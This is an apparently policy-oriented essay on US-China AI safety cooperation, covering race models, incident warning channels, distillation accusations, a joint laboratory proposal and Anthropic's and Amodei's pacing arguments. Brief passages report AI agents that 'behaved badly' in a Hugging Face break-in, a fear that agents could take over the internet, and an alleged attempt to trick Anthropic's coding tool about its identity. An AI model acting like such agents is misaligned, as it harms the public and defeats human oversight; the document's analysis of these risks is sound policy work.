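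Doubling the uncertainty lowers the two thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners then gives less of an advantage. When one country is ahead, the model has another possible outcome, Subversion, in which the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. An American government considering a pause would have to worry about this outcome.

Other work reaches similar results. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that adding dangers such as misuse and misalignment to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), companies facing high risk want to stop if and only if their rivals stop, but they end up in a war of attrition if they can't observe each other well.

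### The older model and the danger of information

Roussel and colleagues build on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models rival development teams rather than states. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. If that team chose a safety level of 0.8, there is an 80% chance that its AI works and a 20% chance of disaster.

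A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, and 0 in a disaster, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues calculate the equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level.

In the model, disaster is less likely when capability matters more than risk-taking (a high μ) and when enmity between teams is low. Extra teams usually make it more likely. More surprisingly, the model is safest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. With two teams, full enmity and μ at 2, the risk of disaster is zero in that case, about 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and about 42% if every team knows all teams' capabilities. A leading team that can see a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead.

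Halving enmity reduces the last two figures considerably, to about 19% and 23%. When enmity and μ are both low, full information can even be safer than private information. Adding competitors raises the risk. With five teams at full enmity and no information, it is 60% instead of zero.

The model gives qualified support to cooperation. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between nations and merging projects, which would reduce both enmity and the number of teams. But an agreement between Washington and Beijing would leave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google competing with each other unless it also bound the companies. The companies already know roughly where they stand from public test scores, but the model's result on information suggests that officials might make a close race more dangerous if they disclosed the abilities of unreleased systems. The model does not cover information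 about accidents or safety methods, which most advocates of talks want to exchange.

### What talks reveal about the rival

Jeannette Chu was the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, so she might be expected to be wary of engaging with China. At an Asia Society event in July 2026, she said that talking to Chinese officials gives Americans "visibility into where China is going" with AI, and into its successes and failures. She asked whether the United States wanted to lose the chance to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026) reports that other former senior officials also thought a dialogue would serve national security, even if it was held only for the sake of talking.

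This argument is the most likely to persuade someone who wants the United States to win, because it doesn't depend on China's goodwill. Its weakness is that Chinese officials can read it too, and if each delegation comes to learn about the other's vulnerabilities, both will say as little as possible.

Talks probably yield more when each side wants the other to have the information. A Tsinghua scholar also raises the danger, in aisafetychina, that a malfunction could look like an attack. The country responsible would then badly want the other to believe it was a malfunction, and its officials would have a better chance of convincing their counterparts if they already knew them.

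The delegates also have to be able to answer each other's questions. Knight and Singer say the 2024 Geneva session failed because the Americans sent technical experts to discuss technical risk, while China sent diplomats who were more concerned with foreign policy and chip controls. They suggest including specialists who work outside government but close to it, such as those from Tsinghua and the Shanghai AI Lab. Otherwise, the trade officials who run the 2026 dialogue could have the same problem.

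### Steps that need little trust

Knight and Singer want the two countries to discuss how they look for dangers in AI models, but not what they find. Officials could compare ways of organising red teams, which attack a model to expose its weaknesses, while keeping their most effective attacks secret. They could also discuss how to run laboratory studies of whether a model helps people with dangerous biology. Such studies can use harmless stand-ins for dangerous experiments, and neither side need reveal how its experts get useful help from the model.

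They treat safeguards in the same way. The countries could discuss content filters and limits on use, which work from outside a model, but not methods that require access to its inner workings. The separation will not always be clean, since describing a good test may reveal what it found. Still, much of the proposed exchange concerns laboratory safety and experimental design, which are hardly secret.

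A warning line requires even less, since Sun thinks it can work without prior trust. On military AI, Sun would build on principles the two countries already accept rather than rush into technical cooperation, which distrust and the difficulty of verification would hinder. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing forum modelled partly on the two countries' military maritime talks. In their view, such talks survive when they are held regularly, stay narrow and have practical or strategic value for both sides.

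Working relationships take time to build, which is one reason to start before an emergency. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) found that earlier engagement helped the United States and the Soviet Union cooperate on nuclear safety, and that the lack of it hindered similar cooperation with China and Pakistan.

Small steps can also help two countries that do not intend to slow down. In the invented game, suppose shared testing methods cut the risk from 0.1 to 0.05 without changing who wins. Each country's expected payoff from a mutual race would then rise from 49.5 to 52.25. But safety work can also make racing more tempting, which is a problem for anyone who wants both better safety research and a mutual pause. If it cut the risk from 0.5 to 0.4, a country racing alone would expect 60, more than the 55 from mutual restraint, so restraint would no longer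 be stable.

### Whether the race already rules out restraint

Many people argue that if Americans do not build superintelligence, the Chinese will. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post that disputes this reasoning, quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who in 2024 called the hope for an international safety treaty "fanciful". The argument is sound if the danger is low enough that racing is each country's best choice whatever the other does, or if each country is sure that the other won't stop.

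Rendall and colleagues doubt that the two countries are locked into a race. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and no clear public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. They also cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people linked to the United States created almost all of the narrative that China is racing for superintelligence. The US government had also allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which a government in an all-out race would not do.

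Some of this evidence has already weakened, since the Commerce Department tightened chip restrictions in November 2026, the month after Rendall and colleagues published. There is also evidence on the other side. Roussel and colleagues mention that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. American officials can't be expected to ignore such ambitions, even though they are a company's and not a government programme.

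The two countries seem to be competing hard without having committed themselves to racing at any cost. Rendall and colleagues fear that talk of a race could change this by convincing Beijing that it must join one. In any case, the objection applies only to limits on development, since two governments can race and still warn each other about a runaway AI agent.

### Different estimates of the risk

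The invented game gives both countries the same estimate of the risk, which real governments may not share. Suppose Washington puts the risk at 0.5 and Beijing puts it at 0.1. Beijing expects 90 from racing alone and 55 from restraint, so it races. Washington would prefer mutual restraint, but once it knows Beijing will race, it races too, because it expects 27.5 from racing and only 5 from holding back. The outcome is the same if the estimates are swapped. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out these differences in belief.

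They do argue that concern about losing control of AI is rising, citing expert statements, opinion polls and new government institutes. But most of this evidence is Western, and the government measures date from 2023 and 2024. Trump has resisted rules since then, which suggests that concern in the White House has not risen steadily.

There are some signs of growing concern in China. The research group Concordia AI found that monthly Chinese output of papers on frontier AI safety rose by roughly 60% between June 2025 and April 2026, according to a column in Jewish World Review. According to Knight and Singer, the Shanghai AI Lab tested 18 models in 2025 and found biological and chemical risks in most of them. China's leaders may not be as worried as its researchers, but shared tests could at least give both governments the same facts to discuss.

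Disagreement about the risk is a serious obstacle to a mutual pause but a much smaller one to modest cooperation. A government that puts the chance of an AI disaster at 2% can still want a phone call if a foreign AI system breaks into its hospitals' computers.

### A joint laboratory

Goldstein and Salib propose a far more ambitious plan, in which the United States and China would jointly run the best AI laboratory in the world. They reject disarmament because a country that gives up missiles can spend the money on schools, while one that gives up advanced AI also loses new medicines and economic growth. But a model is software, so the leading country could copy it for its rival at almost no cost. If both always had the best model, neither could use it to dominate the other.

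A simple promise to share would not be credible, since either country could hand over an inferior model and keep a better one secret. The proposed joint laboratory is meant to solve that problem. It would merge a leading company from each country, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, into OpenSeek, with one American and one Chinese chief executive. The two governments would have equal control and take equal shares of the profits in tax. They would also put their AI investment into the laboratory until it had the world's largest stock of compute.

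The laboratory would train one base model and adapt it separately for each country. The United States and China would also each get roughly half of the compute for running models. Goldstein and Salib point out that the best model is of little use to a country that can run only a ten-thousandth as many copies as its rival.

Credibility is still a problem, because the laboratory reassures both countries only while each believes that the other isn't building a better model elsewhere. Goldstein and Salib expect the strongest systems to need large, conspicuous facilities, which would make cheating easier to spot. That would help more against a secret programme built from nothing than against an existing company that trained a better model in a known data centre and did not announce it.

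Dividing compute equally would also require the United States to give up the advantage its export controls are meant to protect, and no American government is likely to agree to that soon. Salib has since proposed another way to reach an agreement, using trade pressure.

Choosing which companies should join is also difficult. If OpenAI joined but Anthropic and Google did not, the laboratory would have to stay ahead of them. If the governments forced every leading developer to join, two states would control the most powerful technology with no competitor to expose their mistakes.

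Goldstein and Salib expect a joint laboratory to be more careful about safety, because neither country would fear falling behind the other. But their plan also requires the laboratory to stay ahead of every other developer, which would give its managers the same reason to cut corners that companies have now.

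## The case against cooperating

Opponents of safety cooperation with China can still want Washington to take Beijing's calls in a crisis. They object to going further, through shared tests, joint research or limits on development. They think that Beijing would exploit such arrangements, and that American developers would give up time or secrets for promises they could not rely on.

### An early statement

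Emily de la Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic made most of the objections in March 2024, two months before officials met in Geneva. Both are senior fellows at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on China. In Force Distance Times' *Cooperate or Compete?* (2024), they conclude that cooperation "should be earned, not assumed". They predict that Beijing will offer to cooperate on AI safety in exchange for easier access to American technology and data. They also expect it to sign agreements that make American companies less competitive, break those agreements, and then demand more concessions in return for complying.

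Their evidence is China's record in other fields, including stolen reactor designs, sanctions on North Korea and promises about coal. They also cite COVID-19, which they say probably came from a Chinese laboratory that received American money. The origin of the virus remains disputed, but they also point out that Beijing withheld critical information early in the outbreak. This is their most relevant example for the incident channel, which works only if a government passes on bad news early.

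### Safety talk in exchange for chips

The first prediction rests on bargaining. If Washington badly wants China to be careful with AI, Beijing can ask for something in return, and it wants computing power most.

Chinese officials do bring up AI safety and chips together. On 9 September 2026 a commerce ministry spokesperson said China was willing to hold constructive talks on AI risks, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). In the same statement the spokesperson accused the United States of pursuing a monopoly on computing power and promised countermeasures if it acted against Chinese companies. The ministry did not say that talks would depend on chips, but an American negotiator could reasonably expect the subject to come up.

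Even so, Beijing does not appear to have got the exchange that de la Bruyère and Picarsic feared. American officials kept the chip rules out of the September talks, and the Commerce Department tightened them three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen. Xi still went ahead with the meeting. That exchange may still come later, once Washington has more invested in the dialogue.

The prediction that Beijing would ask for chips in return is a better reason to refuse a bad trade than to refuse to talk. A warning line would protect both countries, so neither should need a concession to agree to it. If Beijing did ask for chips, Washington could refuse, and the only loss would be the warning line.

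### Promises that China might break

If both governments agreed to cap the size of training runs and China secretly ignored the cap, American companies would lose ground by complying, and Washington might not find out until a Chinese model overtook theirs. This is a strong objection to a binding limit that nobody can check. In the race game with a disaster risk of 0.5, holding back made sense only if a country was more than about 82% confident that its rival would do the same. Someone who shares the view of China in Force Distance Times would be far less confident than that.

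Incident warnings, by contrast, can be useful even if one side withholds some of them. If ten Chinese AI systems went badly wrong over several years and Beijing reported only two, American officials would still learn of two incidents they might otherwise have missed or misread. China's failure to report the other eight would not make American models weaker.

But an unreliable channel can do some harm. Officials who expect a call may be slower to act on information from their own networks. A false report from Beijing could also delay Washington's response by a few hours. These are reasons to verify every message and to keep funding independent detection.

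Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance at a Singapore research institute, has milder doubts. He told Lim and Kok that the proposed mechanism was easily achievable as a confidence-building measure, but he questioned whether the two governments would use it effectively and expected it to change little about the competition. His doubts are a reason not to exaggerate what the channel can achieve, but hardly a reason to oppose having one.

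### The distillation accusations

Opponents also point to what Chinese companies are doing now. The fullest official account is an advisory published on 8 September by the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), the American agencies for electronic intelligence, civilian cybersecurity and federal policing. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens (short pieces of text that models process) from American models since at least late 2024.

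American developers don't offer their models in China, so the agencies say the companies sent requests through "transfer stations", a grey market of intermediaries that hide where a request comes from. Teams of engineers allegedly shared premium subscriptions to save money, and software switched requests to another route when a developer blocked one. They also say MiniMax tried to trick Anthropic's coding tool into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

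This fits Anthropic's earlier report, from February 2026, of about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and 16 million exchanges with its models. The White House had made the official accusation in April, when its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote a memo about "industrial-scale" campaigns.

The public advisory is mostly a list of conclusions. The agencies did not publish account records, network logs or the method by which they traced the requests to each company. They go beyond saying that the companies used distillation and claim that it is the core of their work, but they give no measure of how much the copied data improved any model. They also say the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns, which does not mean it approved or ordered them.

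Some details are also inconsistent. The agencies list twelve American models that DeepSeek supposedly used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, before at least eight of the twelve existed. Its later updates to R1 and V3 may explain part of the list, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, after the period the agencies give. Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI has published, so Moonshot could have run it without an OpenAI account. These oddities suggest that someone compiled the lists carelessly, but they don't make the central accusation unlikely.

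China's denial left much of that accusation unanswered. The foreign ministry's spokeswoman, Mao Ning, told reporters on 9 September that she had not read the reports and attributed China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026). The commerce ministry called the accusations groundless, but also defended distillation as a common practice and said American firms had distilled many Chinese models. In Xinhua's account, its spokesperson did not address the fake accounts or the intermediaries. The comparison with American firms is also weak, because Chinese developers publish many of their models for others to use, whereas the American complaint is about evading a ban.

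Several Chinese companies probably distilled American models on a large scale and broke the terms of use in doing so. How much this contributed to their progress is much less certain. Kratsios himself argued that distilled models are a fragile foundation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). That argument is hard to reconcile with the fear that the same models are close to overtaking American ones.

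The accusations matter to cooperation mainly as evidence of whether the accused companies can be trusted. A company that used fake accounts to copy a competitor might also misuse a confidential safety test, so an American developer has good reason not to share one. An article in Just Security adds that copied abilities could reach China's armed forces through the country's policy of sharing technology between civilian and military users.

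Yet the companies did all this through ordinary commercial access, without any safety agreement, and ending the government dialogue would not close the fake accounts. The agencies advise American developers to detect suspicious accounts, give suspected copiers worse answers, and share what they learn with each other.

### Whether Chinese developers answer to Beijing

In April 2025 the House China committee accused DeepSeek of direct ties to China's security and surveillance apparatus. It described the company's website and app as a channel for gathering intelligence on Americans, CyberScoop reported. A year later Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, told the same committee that Chinese companies and state-backed operatives were using increasingly aggressive methods to steal American AI. If Chinese developers cannot refuse the state, one that signs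 an agreement can comply only if Beijing allows it.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House China committee published the longest recent statement of this view in a joint report on 20 November, the day after the Shenzhen meeting. The committees' Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, had spent seven months investigating why American companies use Chinese open-weight models. They write that the developers of these models increasingly "answer to Beijing".

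The report's evidence is strongest on how American companies use the models, because the companies supplied it. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, which handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts and summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that had each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operations, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash estimated that replacing one of them, part of a larger system, could take six months.

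Neither company had paid a Chinese developer. The committees called their cases "illustrative, not exhaustive". Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reviewed parts of the report and found no allegation that any company had broken the law.

The evidence on state influence is more mixed. The chairmen cite an instruction from China's cabinet to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", as well as state investment funds and subsidised compute. These show that the government supports the industry and wants foreigners to use its products, but not that officials choose what goes into a model. The chairmen also say that a company that adopts a model brings in the influence of the people who trained it, and that ordinary tests may miss differences in how Chinese models behave. Both claims could be true, but a danger that tests can't detect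 is hard to disprove. The report has a classified annex, so the committees may have better evidence than the public can see.

The chairmen compare the models to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove. The comparison works well for the cost of replacement but less well for spying, since a model that runs on an American company's own servers need not send anything to its developer. According to IANS, the committees accept that user data is much less likely to go directly to China when the models run on American servers. Their 2025 warning about DeepSeek's app concerned a different risk, because that service collected users' data itself.

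In July 2026 several Chinese technology companies refused to meet a visiting delegation of advisers to Congress. *Chinese tech firms’ ‘snub’ to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* (Razdan, 2026) reports that observers saw the refusal as a sign of Beijing's new approach to technology diplomacy. Officials may well have told the companies to stay away, but the companies' own lawyers might have given the same advice, because the delegation arrived just as Washington was accusing Moonshot of misusing Anthropic's models.

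China's government can probably compel its AI companies to do a great deal, even if it rarely directs their daily work. That weakens the case for private deals between American and Chinese developers. It has nearly the opposite effect on the case for talks between governments, because a state that controls its companies can make them keep an agreement. The chairmen mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If it can do that for commercial reasons, it can also tell a developer to delay publishing a model that builds cyberattacks. But it could also order the same developer to cheat, so Beijing's power to enforce an agreement doesn't give outsiders more reason to trust that it will.

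The chairmen's most alarming example also gives a reason for diplomacy. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. The House Homeland Security Committee treats this as an early warning about Chinese AI, but a criminal anywhere can download a published model, so the attack does not by itself implicate the Chinese state. Washington can bar such models from federal contracts, as the committees recommend, but it cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing the next one. Only Beijing or the company can do that, so preventing a release would require asking one of them.

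### Legitimacy

Talks with American officials about AI safety may help the Chinese government, which uses AI to watch its citizens, look like a responsible authority on the subject. De la Bruyère and Picarsic worry that Beijing will use that position to shape global standards that favour Chinese companies and permit its human rights abuses. They want democracies with market economies to write the rules.

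This argument has some merit. Chinese accounts of the 2026 summits emphasise equality between the two countries. In Shanghai in July, Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A joint declaration on the values that should guide AI would give Beijing useful language to quote while committing it to very little.

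A technical channel does little harm if nobody celebrates it. Agreeing on a list of duty officers doesn't mean endorsing a country's treatment of dissidents. Staying out also has a disadvantage for the United States, because China can promote its standards to other countries whether or not Washington takes part. Trump used the Shenzhen meetings to reject global rules altogether, which leaves Xi's China as the larger AI power still offering them.

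### A slowdown on one side

David Sacks, a technology investor and Trump's former "AI czar", is the best-known critic of American restraint. In June 2026 he warned that the United States could lose its lead over China, which he put at six to nine months, if it regulated too much (Moriarty 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). Most estimates from later in the year are shorter, which makes the worry more serious. If the lead is three months, a three-month American pause that China ignored could erase it.

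In September, Amodei and other American executives called for a coordinated slowdown, or pacing. Sacks replied that they were free to slow down without Washington's permission and should stop asking for anything in return. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks would rather discipline the companies through product liability, which lets people sue over harm, than through government approval.

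The reply is in tension with his warning in June, since a voluntary slowdown would also let China catch up. Bolt (2026) suggests in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* that Sacks may not have believed the companies would really slow down alone, which would reconcile the two positions. In any case, Sacks was arguing against domestic regulation. He could hold the same view and still support an incident channel, which does not slow anyone's research.

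The fear of a one-sided slowdown also conflicts with the strongest version of the distillation accusation, which is that Chinese development depends mainly on copying American models. If that is true, a pause in American releases would slow Chinese companies too, because they would have fewer new models to copy. They could still close much of the gap to the models already on sale, but moving far ahead would be harder.

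Even so, this is a good argument against an unconditional American pause. It is a weaker argument against a mutual limit with reliable checks, and it gives almost no reason to avoid talks.

### Trade officials at the table

The officials who negotiate tariffs also lead the 2026 dialogue, and critics of this arrangement can cite a precedent. After the Busan summit in October 2025, the United States suspended for a year a rule that extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. As part of the same deal, China suspended new controls on rare earths. American negotiators had thus already traded a security measure for an economic one. If AI is part of the same negotiations, they might offer leniency toward companies accused of distillation in return for soybean purchases, and call the result progress on safety.

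Bessent has tried to keep the agenda narrow. A few days before the New York meeting, he said that the United States was open to discussing "shared risks" with China (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*). But George Chen of the Asia Group, an American advisory firm, told Lim and Kok that later meetings could take up more sensitive subjects, including distillation and the use of AI in weapons. Washington could use those meetings to press its complaints, or it could drop them in exchange for something else.

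The Busan bargain shows that the danger is real and that refusing to discuss AI would not remove it. No official AI dialogue was under way in 2025, and negotiators gave up the rule anyway. A more direct remedy would be to move the AI talks to security officials, or to let the agencies responsible for export controls veto any concession. Congress could also write the main chip rules into law so that negotiators could not suspend them.

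### The argument in Congress

The two chairmen's report contains plenty of material that opponents of cooperation can use, but it does not make a case for ending the talks. Its five groups of recommendations cover building American alternatives, tracking where companies use Chinese models, sharing threat information, punishing illicit copying, and setting rules with allies. Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at FDD, took the same view the day it came out. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that he thought the report was important because it warned that the United States was not competing seriously in cheap open models. His remedy was a better American product, which Washington could pursue while the dialogue continued.

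Other members of Congress want more AI diplomacy with China. Gregory Meeks, Ami Bera and Sara Jacobs led a group of 26 Democrats who urged it on 18 September, shortly before the New York meeting (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China*, 2026). Their party will control both houses from January 2027 (Parekh, *AI*, 2026), so Garbarino and Moolenaar will lose their chairmanships. That may help the dialogue more than it helps China's access to chips, since a Democratic president, Biden, introduced the broad chip restrictions in 2022.

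## The case for securing an American lead before bargaining

Anthropic wants American and Chinese experts to discuss AI safety, but it also wants the United States to be much further ahead when they do. It explains why in *2028* (2026), a paper it published on 14 May, while Trump was visiting Beijing. Its chief executive, Amodei, has since argued that American developers should slow down as well.

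Some people who want the US to secure a lead first would like the same eventual agreement as people who want to cooperate now. The two groups disagree about whether a lead makes that agreement more likely. Anthropic expects China to be more willing to deal with a country that is far ahead of it, while critics expect China to refuse any deal that would keep it behind.

### From chips to bargaining power

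The argument starts with Anthropic's view that Chinese developers have excellent researchers, cheap energy and plenty of data, but lack the chips to keep up. Anthropic says they have used two methods to stay within months of the American frontier.

Chinese companies can draw on American technology by getting American chips despite the export controls and by distilling American models. Federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, because the American rules cover the sale of chips but not their remote use. According to the Financial Times, Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, train their main models this way in Southeast Asia.

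Anthropic thinks that closing both routes could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It asks for tighter controls with more money to enforce them, a law stating clearly that distillation attacks are illegal, and government help selling American AI abroad. Chip controls would also hinder distillation, since a developer needs a lot of compute to train a model on copied outputs.

With a lead of that size, China would not match a model released in America in 2028 until 2029 or 2030. Anthropic expects democracies to use that time to repair their software and write the rules for advanced AI. In a close race, companies on both sides would feel pressure to skip safety tests, and governments would hesitate to regulate. Anthropic also thinks a clear lead would attract allies and give Washington leverage over Beijing. It writes that the prospects for safety talks are "best when the US maintains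 a large capabilities advantage".

Amodei had given a simpler version in an earlier interview with ChinaTalk. If the United States were two years ahead, he said, it might spend six months making its own systems safe. If the two countries were level, the United States would have to worry both that China's AI was unsafe and that China would use it to dominate others. Amodei liked export controls because they could extend the lead without making American companies go faster.

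The paper explains how to gain a lead in much more detail than how to bargain with one. It does not name an agreement that Washington should seek, or say what Beijing would get in return. A lead would also reduce Washington's need for a deal, even though it would give Washington more power to obtain one. A government that is two years ahead, and expects to be three years ahead soon, has little reason to stop and negotiate.

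### The compute figures

Anthropic cites an analysis of the product plans of Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, and Huawei, its main Chinese rival. By that analysis, Huawei would produce 4% as much total processing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Google and Amazon also make their own chips, which adds to the American total.

Anthropic also cites a study that estimated the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its restrictions. This figure is more useful for predicting a lead than the Huawei figures, because it compares what developers in the two countries could use. The Huawei figures compare the output of two companies and leave out smuggled chips, rented chips and other Chinese manufacturers.

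None of these ratios translates easily into a lead in months. If compute mattered as much as Anthropic suggests, one might expect Chinese models to be further behind than the three to seven months that most estimates from 2026 give. Anthropic attributes the small gap to the smuggling, renting and copying. But good methods may also spread quickly through papers and published models, and matching a result may take far less compute than reaching it first. In that case, closing the loopholes would lengthen the lead by less than Anthropic hopes. Anthropic replies that better methods are no substitute for compute, because developers need compute to run the experiments that produce them. This is a good argument when a developer is trying to overtake its rivals, but it is weaker when the developer only wants to stay close.

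In the paper's bad scenario for 2028, Chinese models are only a few months behind American ones, which was roughly the gap in December 2026. This doesn't refute the plan, because the main policies Anthropic wants were not yet fully in place. But those policies would have to widen the gap considerably in about a year to produce the good scenario.

### How a slowdown could leave the lead intact

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) called on the industry to slow down for two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face break-in had convinced Amodei that a more capable group of agents that behaved just as badly could cause a catastrophe. He worried that such a group might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

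Amodei did not ask companies to stop training models. He proposed a plan with three steps, which they and their governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as its own employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Parts of this are legally difficult without help from governments.
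3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can, and take seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

In the same essay, Amodei asked Washington not to sell China advanced chips or the machines that make them, and to act against smuggling and remote access, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). Global Times (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* that he thought such measures could widen the American lead "significantly over the next 3-5 years". He also accepted that a worldwide slowdown would need China's cooperation.

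Until China cooperates, Amodei would limit the slowdown to the size of the American lead. Bauschard (2026) explains in *The Race to What?* that if American companies slow down by more than their lead over Chinese projects, those projects could pull ahead. Export controls matter to the plan because they raise this limit. For a hypothetical example, suppose the lead is four months, the slowdown lasts two years, and we measure progress in months of work at today's American speed.

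| | China at full speed | Controls slow China by a third |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese progress in two years | 24 months | 16 months |
| Progress the US can give up and end level | 4 months | 12 months |
| Progress the US can give up and keep its four-month lead | None | 8 months |

Amodei thinks an extra year or two for safety work could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. On these numbers, the United States could take one extra year without China's agreement, but only if the controls worked well and Washington accepted ending up level with China. With no controls and no agreement, it could take four months at most.

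The follow-up essay in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), took the same approach. It said that halting AI development was infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. It supported coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls", and praised the White House in a footnote for agreeing to the incident channel.

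Most of the essay concerned American law. Amodei's proposals included a speed limit on AI that improves itself, with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. The American lead on Raschka's measure was 93 days in early December, so a single wait could use up much of it. The loss would be smaller than the full wait, because developers could keep working with their older models. According to Mowshowitz's (2026) summary in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei answers this worry by arguing that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. To restrain China, he supports three bills, known as MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

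In early December, Amodei said he would support a pause if it were part of a verifiable worldwide freeze that included China (Betz, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, 2026), but he doubted that such an agreement would last. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) reports that he preferred national regulation, chip controls and limits on distillation. His position had changed only slightly since November, because he still didn't expect such a freeze.

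Bessent agrees with Amodei that a Chinese lead would be dangerous, but he sees an American lead as the best defence. Qi (2026) reports in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* that Bessent has said AI companies should answer for what they create, but that staying ahead of China is important. Amodei wants to use part of the lead for safety work. Both views support the same chip controls today. If those controls produced an 18-month lead, Amodei would have a reason to slow American companies down, while someone who valued the lead purely as a defence would want to keep all of it.

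Most safety work may not require a lead at all. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety measures would affect the race so little that it is unclear whether they would help or hurt the American side. If so, Washington could require better testing now, without waiting for tighter chip controls. Whether to accept a real slowdown would remain an open question, since that would set the American side back much more.

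### Ding's seven objections

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, responded to Anthropic's paper about two weeks after it appeared. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he compares the company's views to religious doctrine and disputes seven of its assumptions. The first is about when AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything will arrive. In January 2025 Amodei expected it by 2026 or 2027, and by May 2026 the company's date was 2028. Ding has been hearing since 2017 that such systems are two years away.

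Ding's main objection concerns diffusion, the spread of a technology from its inventors to its users. Anthropic expects a state that controls a new AI capability, such as coordinating a drone swarm, to deploy it "in weeks, not years". Ding has studied more than ten general-purpose technologies (those that change many industries, like electricity) and found that they all spread slowly. Electricity took decades to transform armed forces, mainly through communications, transport and logistics, and much less through spectacular weapons.

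The delay comes largely from having to reorganise work. Ding gives the example of three OpenAI engineers who built a software product without writing any code by hand. For a while they spent every Friday cleaning up bad AI output. Their main job became designing the environment the AI agents worked in and the feedback that corrected them. An army or a national economy would have to make similar changes on a far larger scale.

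If Ding is right, chip controls look less attractive. They help the United States most if AI decides the balance of power within two or three years, before China can replace the chips it has lost. Over ten years or more, they might weaken the United States by pushing China to build its own advanced chips and suppliers to arrange their business so that later American controls don't affect them.

Ding also rejects the assumption that China would put AI to use faster than the United States if their models were equally good. Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, and his research finds that China's military and civilian industries share technology less efficiently than America's. If he is right, the United States could be safe with a smaller lead than Anthropic wants.

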